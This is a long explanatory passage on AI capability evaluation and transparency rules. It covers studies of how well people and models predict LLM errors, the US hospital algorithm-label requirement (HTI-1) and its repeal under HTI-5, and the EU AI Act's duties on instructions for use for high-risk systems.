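Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can recognise a bad answer when they read it. In two main experiments with 301 people in total, each person read 40 questions with answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they took from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Readers normally see only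 the text of an answer, not these probabilities.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' judgments reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the models' answers on it.

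In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Readers paid attention to phrases such as "I am not sure". But long explanations also made readers more confident without making them better at spotting errors. Their AUROC for spotting errors was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was.

The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' estimates were clearly better in these cases, but the researchers selected the cases afterwards and did not test a working system. The readers' own final answers to the questions didn't improve, because the readers knew too little to correct the model. In an organisation with experts, staff could pass them the doubtful answers.

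This useful signal didn't require any interpretability research, because Steyvers and colleagues read the probabilities through providers' APIs. The calibration figures that laboratories publish describe the model's confidence, not how readers interpret its prose.

### Predicting success on a single task

Ideally, a deployer would know before using a model whether it will succeed at a given task. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) present a method for predicting this by rating tasks and models on the same scales.

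1. The researchers wrote 18 scales from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and examples for each level. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is. They also rated how hard it is to guess the answer.
2. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.
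3. Each of 15 models answered all the questions. For each scale, the researchers plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions on which some other demand was higher. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. For each model, a simple classifier learned to predict success on a question from the question's ratings alone.

The curve in the third step has the form

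P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))),

where d is the demand, a is the model's ability and k sets how steeply success falls. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k were 1.2 (an invented value), it would answer 94 per cent of questions correctly at level 2, 59 per cent at level 4 and 30 per cent at level 5.

For a worked example, take a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and two mathematics tests that both claim to measure reasoning.

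| | Model's ability | Typical GSM8K question | Typical OlymMATH Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | about 4 to 5 |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | about 4 to 5 |
| Inductive reasoning | 4.2 | 0 | about 4 to 5 |
| Share the model got right | | 90.5 per cent | 13.3 per cent |

On GSM8K, the model's abilities are far above what the questions demand, so it should nearly always succeed. On OlymMATH Hard, several demands are close to or above its abilities at once, and it usually fails. The model scored lower on GPQA (59.1 per cent) than on the easy version of OlymMATH (61.8 per cent), even though GPQA demands less reasoning. The scales explain this result by GPQA's additional demand for knowledge of natural and applied science.

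Zhou and colleagues compared their predictions with those of two classifiers that work from the text of the question. One was a language model they trained for the purpose, and the other used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The table shows the average AUROC for each method.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
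| Similar to the training questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

A model's average score has an AUROC of 0.5 because it assigns every question the same chance of success. The ratings did much better and were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 on familiar questions and 0.04 on new benchmarks. They also compare well with the readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, even though those readers had seen the answer. However, the questions and models were different.

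Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, reports that the predictions are about 88 per cent accurate for models such as GPT-4o. This is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of all the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted success would be right 71 per cent of the time.

The figures for new benchmarks matter most to deployers, because their tasks will rarely resemble the test questions. An earlier version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), lists the AUROC on new benchmarks for each model. It was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, the most accurate model tested. The researchers partly blame a shortage of very hard questions, which leaves few failures to learn from. If they are right, the method will need harder questions with each generation of models. The method also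 covers only text questions, not the long tasks that models now carry out as agents.

### Whether the boundary has become easier to foresee

Models can do many more tasks than they could in 2023, and a current model might well solve the brand case, but their capabilities are still uneven. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people solved 96.1 per cent of them on average. GPT-5.5, the best model, solved 10.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent. Newer models may do better, but nobody who had watched Fable 5 write software would have expected such a low score. The gap between the results on scripted and real patient messages is another example of this unevenness.

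The kinds of failure also change as models improve. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), weaker models failed mainly at using tools and planning. For example, Nova 1 Pro was supposed to find customers in the gold loyalty tier but searched for a customer whose ID was "gold". Stronger models had mostly mastered such steps, and their failures came from not working out what the context implied. Users of a stronger model would see fewer failures but would probably find them harder to spot, because a wrong inference from context may look like competent work, while a broken search is easy to notice.

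Some failures have lasted through several generations of models, but others differ between generations. *LifeVal* (2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, on 169 consumer tasks. Only GPT-5.2 ran out of tokens before it gave an answer. GPT-6 Astra more often left a required action undone or reported that it couldn't find or verify something. Users can at least see such a report and act on it.

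The most consistent failure across the five models was giving wrong information or a wrong recommendation, and the models often missed key facts in personal conversations. GPT-4 failed in a similar way in 2023 on the brand case, where the decisive details were in the interviews. Deployers whose work depends on facts mentioned in passing can reasonably expect similar failures.

The effect of a task's length is also fairly predictable. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) cites evidence that models fail at coding tasks at a constant rate over time. If so, the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person t hours is

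P(success) = 0.5^(t / T),

where T is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The paper gives a T of up to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. By this formula, Mythos would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. The paper finds that newer models have mostly stretched this curve without changing its shape. A deployer can use it to decide how much work to hand over before someone checks the result, though not to tell which of two equally long tasks will fail.

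People may have become better at anticipating failures as they have gained experience with these models. The direct measurements by Vafa and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show whether this has happened. The boundary between the tasks models can do and the tasks they fail seems easier to describe than it was in 2023, because researchers have found some regularities in it. But for a person with a single task and a fluent answer, it is probably still about as hard to tell which side of the boundary the task falls on.

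### What a document would have to contain

An average benchmark score depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. Llama 3.1 405B got 62 per cent of the natural-science questions right in the test by Zhou and colleagues. They calculate that the same model would score below 40 per cent if the hardest questions appeared many more times. So if a provider reports an average of 88 per cent (an invented figure), a firm that uses the model for a different mix of work may see a different success rate.

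| Kind of task | Success rate | Share of the benchmark | Share of the firm's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | 95 per cent | 60 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Find figures in a report | 90 per cent | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Recommend a course of action from data and interviews | 40 per cent | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Average success rate | | 88 per cent | 66 per cent |

The average of 88 per cent would mislead the firm, and even the correct average of 66 per cent wouldn't tell it what to do. The separate success rates would. The firm could leave the recommendations to its staff and use the model for the rest, where it would succeed 92 per cent of the time. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, makes the general point that the value of a model depends on whether users can find the areas where it is reliable, and not just on its average quality. (The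 same unevenness is an argument for licensing models by use.)

A provider's document would therefore have to give success rates by kind of task and level of difficulty, with the number of cases behind each. It would also have to describe the tasks, because the name of a benchmark can mislead. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the 20 benchmarks in their study measured what it was supposed to measure and nothing else. MedCalcBench, for example, is described as a test of medical calculation, but it mostly tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a long patient note. A hospital that wanted a model to calculate doses could wrongly take a high score as evidence that the model calculates well.

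The document would also need to describe the recurring failures and how they appear to a user, such as whether the model reports that it is stuck or gives a confident wrong answer. If the model can supply a confidence score, the document should explain how to get it and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The document has to state the exact model version that all of this applies to, since the failures of GPT-5.2 were slightly different from those of GPT-6 Astra. The deployer would also need the scales or descriptions that the provider used to sort tasks, so that it can sort its own in the same way.

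Providers could produce all of this from behavioural evidence. Knowledge of the mechanism might help with tasks unlike any in the document, where predictions from past results are weakest. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which researchers trained networks on an artificial task whose answers depended on five intermediate sums. They used probes to measure how well the networks had learned each sum. The networks had learned some sums better than others, which explained part of the unevenness in their answers. But the researchers knew which sums to look for because they had designed the task. As they point out, in a large model one rarely knows which intermediate quantities a task requires.

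So for now, a deployer with an unfamiliar kind of task has to try the model on it. About 100 graded cases are enough to estimate the success rate to within ten percentage points. In the brand case, a few trial runs by someone who knew the right answer would probably have shown that GPT-4 needed close supervision.

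## The US rule on labels for hospital prediction tools, and its repeal

Since January 2025, US federal rules have required companies that sell certified hospital record software to supply a label with every prediction tool they build into it. Officials hoped the labels would lead hospitals to choose better tools, including better sepsis alerts. They repealed the requirement, effective 28 December 2026, partly because they had no evidence that anyone had read a label.

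### What the label had to contain

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals need certified software for some programmes of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Certified software therefore supports care at more than 96 per cent of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, so a condition of certification affects nearly all hospitals.

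ONC's HTI-1 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), made the label such a condition. It applied to tools that learn patterns from data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, so it covered simple regressions as well as newer kinds of AI. For each tool supplied with its software, a provider had to give a limited group of users at the hospital access to 31 "source attributes", written in plain language. The provider also had to manage the tool's risks and publish a summary of how it did so.

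The rule lists the attributes under nine headings. The last column of this table shows which of a deployer's questions each heading bears on.

| Subject | Attributes | What the deployer could learn | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Who built the tool, who paid for it, what it outputs | Capability limits, indirectly |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | Capability limits |
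| Uses to avoid | 2 | Unsuitable tasks and patients, known risks and limitations | Capability limits, failure modes |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Whose records the tool learned from, whether it uses certain personal data | Capability limits |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to reduce bias | Failure modes that affect particular groups |
| External validation | 4 | Where, how, by whom and on which patients someone tested it | Capability limits |
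| Measured performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on familiar and new data, studies of patient outcomes | Capability limits, and calibration if reported |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the developer checks the tool over time, results on local data | Capability limits, and calibration if reported |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates and corrects it | Whether the other answers are still current |

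A hospital could use a fully completed label to compare its own patients with those in the training data and to see whether anyone other than the developer had tested the tool. But the rule didn't require providers to carry out external validation. If a provider had no results from other hospitals, the software only had to indicate that the information was unavailable.

The label was also weak on calibration and failure modes. Providers had to report "validity", but the rule didn't name a measure, so they could report an AUROC and leave out calibration. They also had to list known risks and limitations, but could do so in general terms. A nurse who reads that a tool "may perform less well in some populations" can't tell from that which alerts to distrust.

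### Whether it would have exposed the known failures

The original Epic sepsis alert is a fair test of the label, because ONC had predicted that labels would lead hospitals to better sepsis models. A careful reader could have doubted the alert on learning that its developers had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment when clinicians acted, and that its inputs included antibiotics.

A provider could probably have completed all 31 attributes without mentioning that the sepsis alert used medications as an input or how its developers had defined sepsis. ONC required providers to disclose whether a tool used demographic data, social circumstances or health assessments, mainly so that users could judge whether it was fair, but not whether it used medications. "Likelihood of sepsis" would have been an accurate description of the output without explaining the definition. For measured performance,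 the provider could have reported the same AUROC that Epic's own documents gave. The name of whoever had tested the alert externally is the only entry that might have made a hospital hesitate.

The label would have been more likely to expose another well-known failure. In a letter opposing the repeal, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a 2019 study in *Science* of a tool that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. The tool used the cost of a patient's care to measure need. Black patients tend to have lower costs because they have less access to care, so the tool underestimated their needs and passed them over. The rule required a label to describe the tool's output, and if it had read "expected cost of care", someone on a hospital committee might well have asked why the hospital was using cost to measure need.

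A third case in the letter involves a problem that no label could fix. The University of California, San Francisco reported on a model that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that clinics could book a second patient into the same slot. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. The model's predictions may have been quite accurate, but the harm came from the deployer's decision to double-book those patients instead of, say, phoning them the day before.

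None of the 31 attributes required an account of how the model worked internally. The closest ones concerned the model's output and its use of certain personal data as inputs. ONC did write about "explainability" and "interpretability", but according to the California Department of Justice, it meant that developers should be able to explain in plain language how their models are intended to be used. That has little to do with interpretability research.

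A list of the sepsis alert's inputs would have been enough to show that antibiotics were among them. ONC could have added two more attributes, one for all the inputs and one for the exact definition and timing of the predicted outcome. Both would have taken providers very little extra work, since they have to settle these things to train a model.

### Why the agency withdrew it

The proposal to remove the label, known as HTI-5, came out on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the first labels reached hospitals. It appears in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) by ASTP/ONC, as the office was then called. The reasoning was partly political, because President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and told agencies to review what they had done under it. The agency noted that it had first proposed the labels more than six months before that order, but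 it accepted that the labels and the order had similar aims.

The rest of the reasoning concerned the labels themselves:

- Record-software companies had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use the information.
- The agency knew of no public evidence that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. Nor did it know of any that the labels had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or to test one on local data.
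- The expected savings had not appeared. When it introduced the labels, the agency had estimated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years.
- The requirement fell on certified record software and left out many other companies that sell similar AI tools to hospitals.
- Companies complained that the requirement was a burden and held back innovation.

The agency concluded that it had wrongly assumed hospitals and clinicians would find the labels valuable when choosing tools.

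ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) is the final version, released on 26 October, and is milder than the proposal in most respects. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the agency had wanted to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but removed 14 and revised seven. The final rule did, however, remove the label requirement completely. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it also removed the duties to manage a tool's risks and to keep the label's information up to date.

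By then the agency's reasons had shifted a little. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the agency argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

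The cost argument is hard to assess. The agency expects HTI-5 to save companies $108.1 million a year, or about $1.55 billion in present value if the savings continue forever and are discounted at 7 per cent a year. These savings come from every criterion the rule removes or revises, and much of the total has nothing to do with AI. The upper end of the old sepsis estimate is $300 million a year. If the labels had delivered just over a third of that, their benefit would have exceeded the savings from all of HTI-5. The agency's case therefore depends on its view that the labels had almost no benefit.

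ONC also argues that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more products to choose from. That would be a reason to keep the labels, because hospitals with more choices have more use for a standard way to compare them.

The complaint about uneven treatment has some merit, because the label requirement was much weaker for other companies' models that a hospital connects to its record software. The agency considered requiring the software to show clearly when another party's attributes were missing, but did not finalise this, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. The California Department of Justice replies that nearly all hospitals use certified software, so the standards for it influence the whole industry, and the agency shouldn't lower them to match the least regulated companies. Another option was to extend the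 requirement to everyone, but the agency says it lacks the legal authority to set a single policy for all such tools.

### Whether anyone read the labels

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the label opposed its removal. Some commenters argued that the agency was considering the wrong readers. They said that a doctor on a night shift would not study a model's training data, and that the people who needed the label were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who choose tools, buy them and check that they are safe.

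This is a good point, but it doesn't fully answer the agency, which had also found no evidence that administrators used the labels. The dispute therefore depends on how often hospital staff opened the labels and what they did next. Neither side has published figures on this.

The agency based its statement about clinicians' lack of time on a letter from the EHR Association, which represents record-software companies. These companies had to produce the labels, and the EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule, saying that it adopted a number of the association's recommendations. The claim about clinicians is still plausible, given how doctors click through alerts.

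The lack of public evidence is less informative than it seems, because nobody had to publish any. Health record software could count how often users open a label, but HTI-1 didn't require companies to report this. The rule did require the software to export users' feedback on decision support, including the action they took, the date and the place, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). That feedback shows what users did with an alert, but not whether they read the label for the tool that produced it. The labels had also existed for less than a year when the agency proposed to remove them, and a hospital that had bought its tools earlier may have had no decision to make in that time.

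The evidence on the other side is mostly about demand. In August 2022, the California Department of Justice began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in the decision tools they bought. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally had little insight into the vendors' models and said important information was proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

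These answers show that hospitals lacked information before the labels arrived, but they can't show whether hospitals used it afterwards, because the inquiry began more than two years before the first labels. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an organisation of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90 per cent of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents belonged to a group that promotes responsible AI, and some worked for technology firms or universities. Rating transparency as important also required no effort or commitment from them.

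WEDI, an industry group for the exchange of health data, told the agency that physicians had found the decision-support requirement valuable. But that requirement covers the alerts as well as their labels, so the physicians may have been praising the alerts. The coalition's own voluntary model card is more telling. The coalition has introduced it in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, and these systems presumably expect somebody to read it.

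Many organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis alert seven months after labels became compulsory, which supports the agency. But if the Michigan study hadn't persuaded them to switch in four years, a label was unlikely to. Some may have lacked the staff to install the new version, a problem that neither a study nor a label could fix.

People probably seldom read the labels, partly because of how ONC delivered them. The department had announced them as information for "clinical users", and providers had to make them available inside the record software. That location suited doctors with questions about a score better than purchasing committees, which have to decide before the hospital has the software. The rule required providers to publish only the summary of their risk management, so a committee that wanted to compare two products would have had to ask each vendor for the rest.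 A public database of labels would have suited the readers the commenters had in mind and let researchers check the contents.

The California Department of Justice argues that if hospitals found the labels hard to use, ONC should have improved them. This seems logically right to me, though ONC would reply that it had no evidence that a better label would help either. ONC could have tested both positions cheaply by asking a few dozen hospital committees to choose between tools with and without labels, and counting how often the label changed the choice.

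### Whether the FDA's summaries can take its place

If the FDA is responsible for the safety of algorithms, hospitals need to know what it makes public. When the FDA clears a device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. Anyone can read these summaries before buying, which is a clear advantage over the labels.

They often give little detail. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the documents for 692 AI devices. Only 46.1 per cent gave detailed results of performance studies, and 81.6 per cent did not report the age of the people in those studies. 9.0 per cent included a prospective post-market study, which follows a device on new patients after it goes on sale.

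A company may submit more to the FDA than the public summary shows, so the gaps in these summaries don't prove that the tests were never done. But a hospital still can't compare its patients with a study population whose ages the summary leaves out.

Many of the decision-support tools in record software also fall outside the FDA's device review, as Nonalgorithmic points out. For these tools, no FDA summary exists, and the rule against discrimination is the only federal safeguard left. That rule places its duty on the hospital. According to the California Department of Justice, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. Until the repeal takes effect, the label answers much of this question. Afterwards the hospital will still have the duty, but the provider will no longer have to supply the answer.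 (European law, by contrast, makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for informing the deployer.)

### What a hospital can still ask for

The federal requirement gave large and small hospitals the same label. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every update of the model. This is sensible for a large hospital group that can walk away from a deal, but a small hospital that has used the same record software for ten years has much less bargaining power and is also the kind of hospital least able to run its own tests.

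A hospital that does negotiate should ask for more than the 31 attributes. Going by the sepsis alert, it would want:

- a complete list of inputs, including treatments and test orders
- the exact definition of the predicted outcome, and how the developers dated its onset
- performance on scores from before clinicians had acted
- sensitivity, precision and the number of alerts at each threshold the provider recommends
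- a calibration plot, if the tool's output is meant as a probability.

The first two items describe how the provider built the model, and the other three are behavioural evidence. None requires research into the model's internals. They would also be useful for a tool built on a large language model, although a list of inputs explains far less about such a model than about a simple regression.

Even a very good label describes a tool before the hospital has used it. Nonalgorithmic illustrates what later records can add with a Medicare pilot in which AI tools screen treatment requests in six states. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the share rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. So the clinicians approved 58 per cent of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). That may be acceptable for a tool that only sorts out the easy approvals, but it would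 be alarming if the tool's refusals were final. These figures exist because both the AI's decisions and the clinicians' were recorded, and they were released through a public-records lawsuit. A hospital can record both for its own alerts without a federal rule or the vendor's permission.

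## Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The European Union has kept but postponed the kind of rule that the United States is repealing. The EU's 2024 AI Act treats certain uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system will have to supply instructions for use, and the deployer will have to follow them.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. These are systems for listed uses in areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. For systems that form part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

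Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules will cover a stand-alone system already on the market by December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that buys a CV-screening tool in 2027 might therefore use it for years without the provider having to supply instructions. Nobody has to comply with the requirement yet, and it is an open question whether instructions that met it would give a deployer the information it needs.

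### What the instructions must contain

Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must make the operation of a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and contain at least the items in this table. The last column shows which of a deployer's questions each item relates to.

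| Item | Contents | Qualifier | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Provider's identity and contact details | | None of the three |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | | Capability limits |
| (b)(ii) | Expected accuracy "including its metrics", robustness, cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | | Capability limits, failure modes |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse | | Failure modes |
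| (b)(iv) | The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | "where applicable" | Failure modes, case by case |
| (b)(v) | Performance on particular groups of people | "when appropriate" | Capability limits, failure modes |
| (b)(vi) | Specifications for input data, or other relevant information on training and test data | "when appropriate" | Capability limits |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output | "where applicable" | Calibration, if the provider includes it |
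| (c) | Changes the provider planned in advance | "if any" | Whether the other answers will stay current |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpreting outputs | | Failure modes |
| (e) | Hardware, expected lifetime, maintenance | | Upkeep |
| (f) | How to collect, store and interpret the logs | "where relevant" | All three, through the deployer's own checks |

The list is strongest on capability limits. Providers have to state the accuracy that a deployer can expect, along with known and foreseeable circumstances that may change it, so a figure from the provider's own test set isn't enough. With the original Epic sepsis alert, these requirements would probably have helped a hospital more than the US label. Epic would have had to consider whether the alert's accuracy depended on each hospital's billing habits. Specifications for the input data would have shown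 that antibiotics were among the inputs, but only if Epic had thought such specifications "appropriate".

The Act's wording on failure modes comes close to what a deployer needs, because it covers circumstances that lower accuracy or create risks. But as with the US label, a provider could still write something vague, such as that accuracy "may vary with the quality of the CV".

The word "calibration" doesn't appear in the article, and the provider chooses the metrics. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company and 100 of them are suitable.

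| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants put forward | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Unsuitable applicants put forward | 0 of 900 | 80 of 900 |
| Correct decisions | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |

Both tools have an accuracy of 90 per cent, even though Tool A rejects everyone. Sensitivity and specificity would show the difference, but the article doesn't require them. Suppose that 20 of the suitable applicants have foreign degrees, and that Tool B puts forward 8 of those 20 and 72 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 40 per cent for applicants with foreign degrees and 90 per cent for the rest. Under item (b)(v), the provider would report this gap if it considered results for that group appropriate to report. It is hard to think of a case in hiring where group results would be inappropriate, so the qualifier mainly gives a reluctant provider an argument for leaving them out.

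Item (b)(vii) could still cover calibration, because a recruiter can't interpret a score of 70 out of 100 without knowing how many applicants with that score turn out to be suitable. A calibration table would be a simple way to meet the requirement.

### What deployers must do with them

A US hospital could ignore its labels, but a deployer in the EU will have legal duties that depend on the instructions. Article 26 requires it to:

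- use the system in accordance with the instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose
- monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use"
- suspend the system, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that even correct use may present a risk
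- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- use the information from Article 13 in any data protection impact assessment that it has to carry out.

An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system on them, and must tell job applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. These two duties don't depend on what the instructions contain, but most of the others do. If the provider left out specifications for the input data because it decided they weren't "appropriate", the employer has to judge whether its applicants' CVs are representative without knowing what data the system was designed for. If the instructions state only an accuracy of 90 per cent, they give the employer little basis for monitoring the system. Useful instructions might tell the employer to have recruiters reread 100 rejected CVs every month,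 and to stop using the tool if more than five of them belong to suitable applicants. Article 13 doesn't clearly require such a limit.

Article 26 also doesn't require local validation before use. A hospital that followed the original sepsis alert's instructions would have complied with the article, and staff would have found the problem only by monitoring the alert on real patients. The Act treats banks as fulfilling the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules of financial law, which may or may not include checks on the model's errors.

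A deployer can become a provider by changing a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, according to *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), an issue paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. An employer whose staff paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to rank the applicants could become a provider this way, and would then have to write the instructions for use itself.

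### What "interpret a system's output" demands

Suppose a CV-screening tool scores an applicant 35 out of 100. Article 13 might require an explanation of why this applicant got 35, or a model whose workings the recruiter can follow. Or it might only require the provider to explain in the instructions what a score of 35 means and when to distrust it.

Technical usage doesn't settle this. CERRE finds no clear consensus on what transparency, interpretability and explainability mean, and some researchers use them interchangeably. The US standards institute NIST connects interpretability with both why a system made a decision and what the decision means to the user. An explanation of the score would address why the system produced it, and good instructions would cover what it means.

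The case for individual explanations rests on item (b)(iv), which mentions information that helps explain the system's output, and item (d), which mentions technical measures that help deployers interpret it. Spain's AI authority, AESIA (2025), leans toward this reading in a non-binding guide for companies. Its example is a system that grants or denies financial aid to families. AESIA considers such a system non-transparent if the responsible official can't find out which criteria decided each case, or if a rejected family isn't told what would have changed the result.

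The words "where applicable" are a serious problem for this view, because item (b)(iv) wouldn't need them if every high-risk system had to explain each output. Article 86 separately gives a right to an explanation to people whom certain decisions significantly affect. CERRE reads even that right as covering the role the system played in the decision, not the reasons for its output. If item (b)(iv) required those reasons, the recruiter would, oddly, be entitled to a fuller explanation than the rejected applicant.

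The demand for an intelligible model is based on Article 13(1), which covers how providers design a system as well as what they write about it. Recital 72, part of the Act's introductory explanations, adds that deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works". AESIA goes further, defining transparency as the quality of a system that is "fully interpretable and understandable" to everyone who creates it or interacts with it.

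Taken literally, AESIA's definition would rule out any high-risk system built on a large language model, since nobody can fully explain how such a model works. The legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, because the Act obliges the makers of general-purpose models to help other companies build them into systems and comply with the rules. Article 13 also requires only "sufficient" transparency of an "appropriate type and degree", and AESIA qualifies its definition by adding that explainability techniques are only sometimes necessary.

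CERRE calls the instructions the main instrument by which the Act is meant to achieve transparency and interpretability, and the German engineering association VDE describes them as a core element of transparency. The article's structure supports both descriptions, since it requires the instructions to include the information for interpreting outputs and the oversight measures. But if good instructions were always enough, the separate duty to design a transparent system would add nothing.

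The Act is probably best read as requiring the provider to write adequate instructions and to design the system so that such instructions are possible. On that reading, a tool that returned an unexplained score with no stable meaning would not comply, however well the provider described it. The provider could comply without explaining each result if the tool's score were calibrated and its weaknesses documented. No court has tested this reading, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

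None of these three organisations reads the article as requiring mechanistic interpretability. AESIA's definition comes closest, but it concerns the criteria behind a decision, which a provider might identify by testing how the output changes when the input changes. CERRE observes that disclosing a complex model's learned parameters often does little to help people understand it. A company that rents a model over the internet also could not meet a requirement to examine the model's internals. Recital 72 has much stronger wording than the article, but it is a weak basis for such a duty because recitals only help to interpret the binding articles.

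### The missing standard

A European standard could settle much of this dispute. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists the planned standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, as under development. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. This description does not specify what a provider will have to do to make an output interpretable.

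In December 2025, AESIA still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. The work now has three parts, and the parts on logging and human oversight have visibly advanced. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the logging draft entered its enquiry on 28 May 2026, the stage at which national members and other interested parties comment. DIN, the German standards body, lists a September 2026 draft on human oversight in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

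The late standards helped cause the postponement, as Orrick notes. To speed them up, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies in charge, decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. If the transparency draft takes this route and a group of hospitals objects that it ignores calibration, the first version could come out unchanged. Outsiders also have trouble following the work. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, called for more openness about how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

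Two finished standards are of limited help to deployers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission announced formal recognition of EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI. That standard covers a provider's internal processes rather than the information deployers receive. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) describes a published classification of the kinds of information that make an AI system transparent. Buyers can already use it to specify in a contract what they want to know.

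### A CV-screening tool, from model to employer

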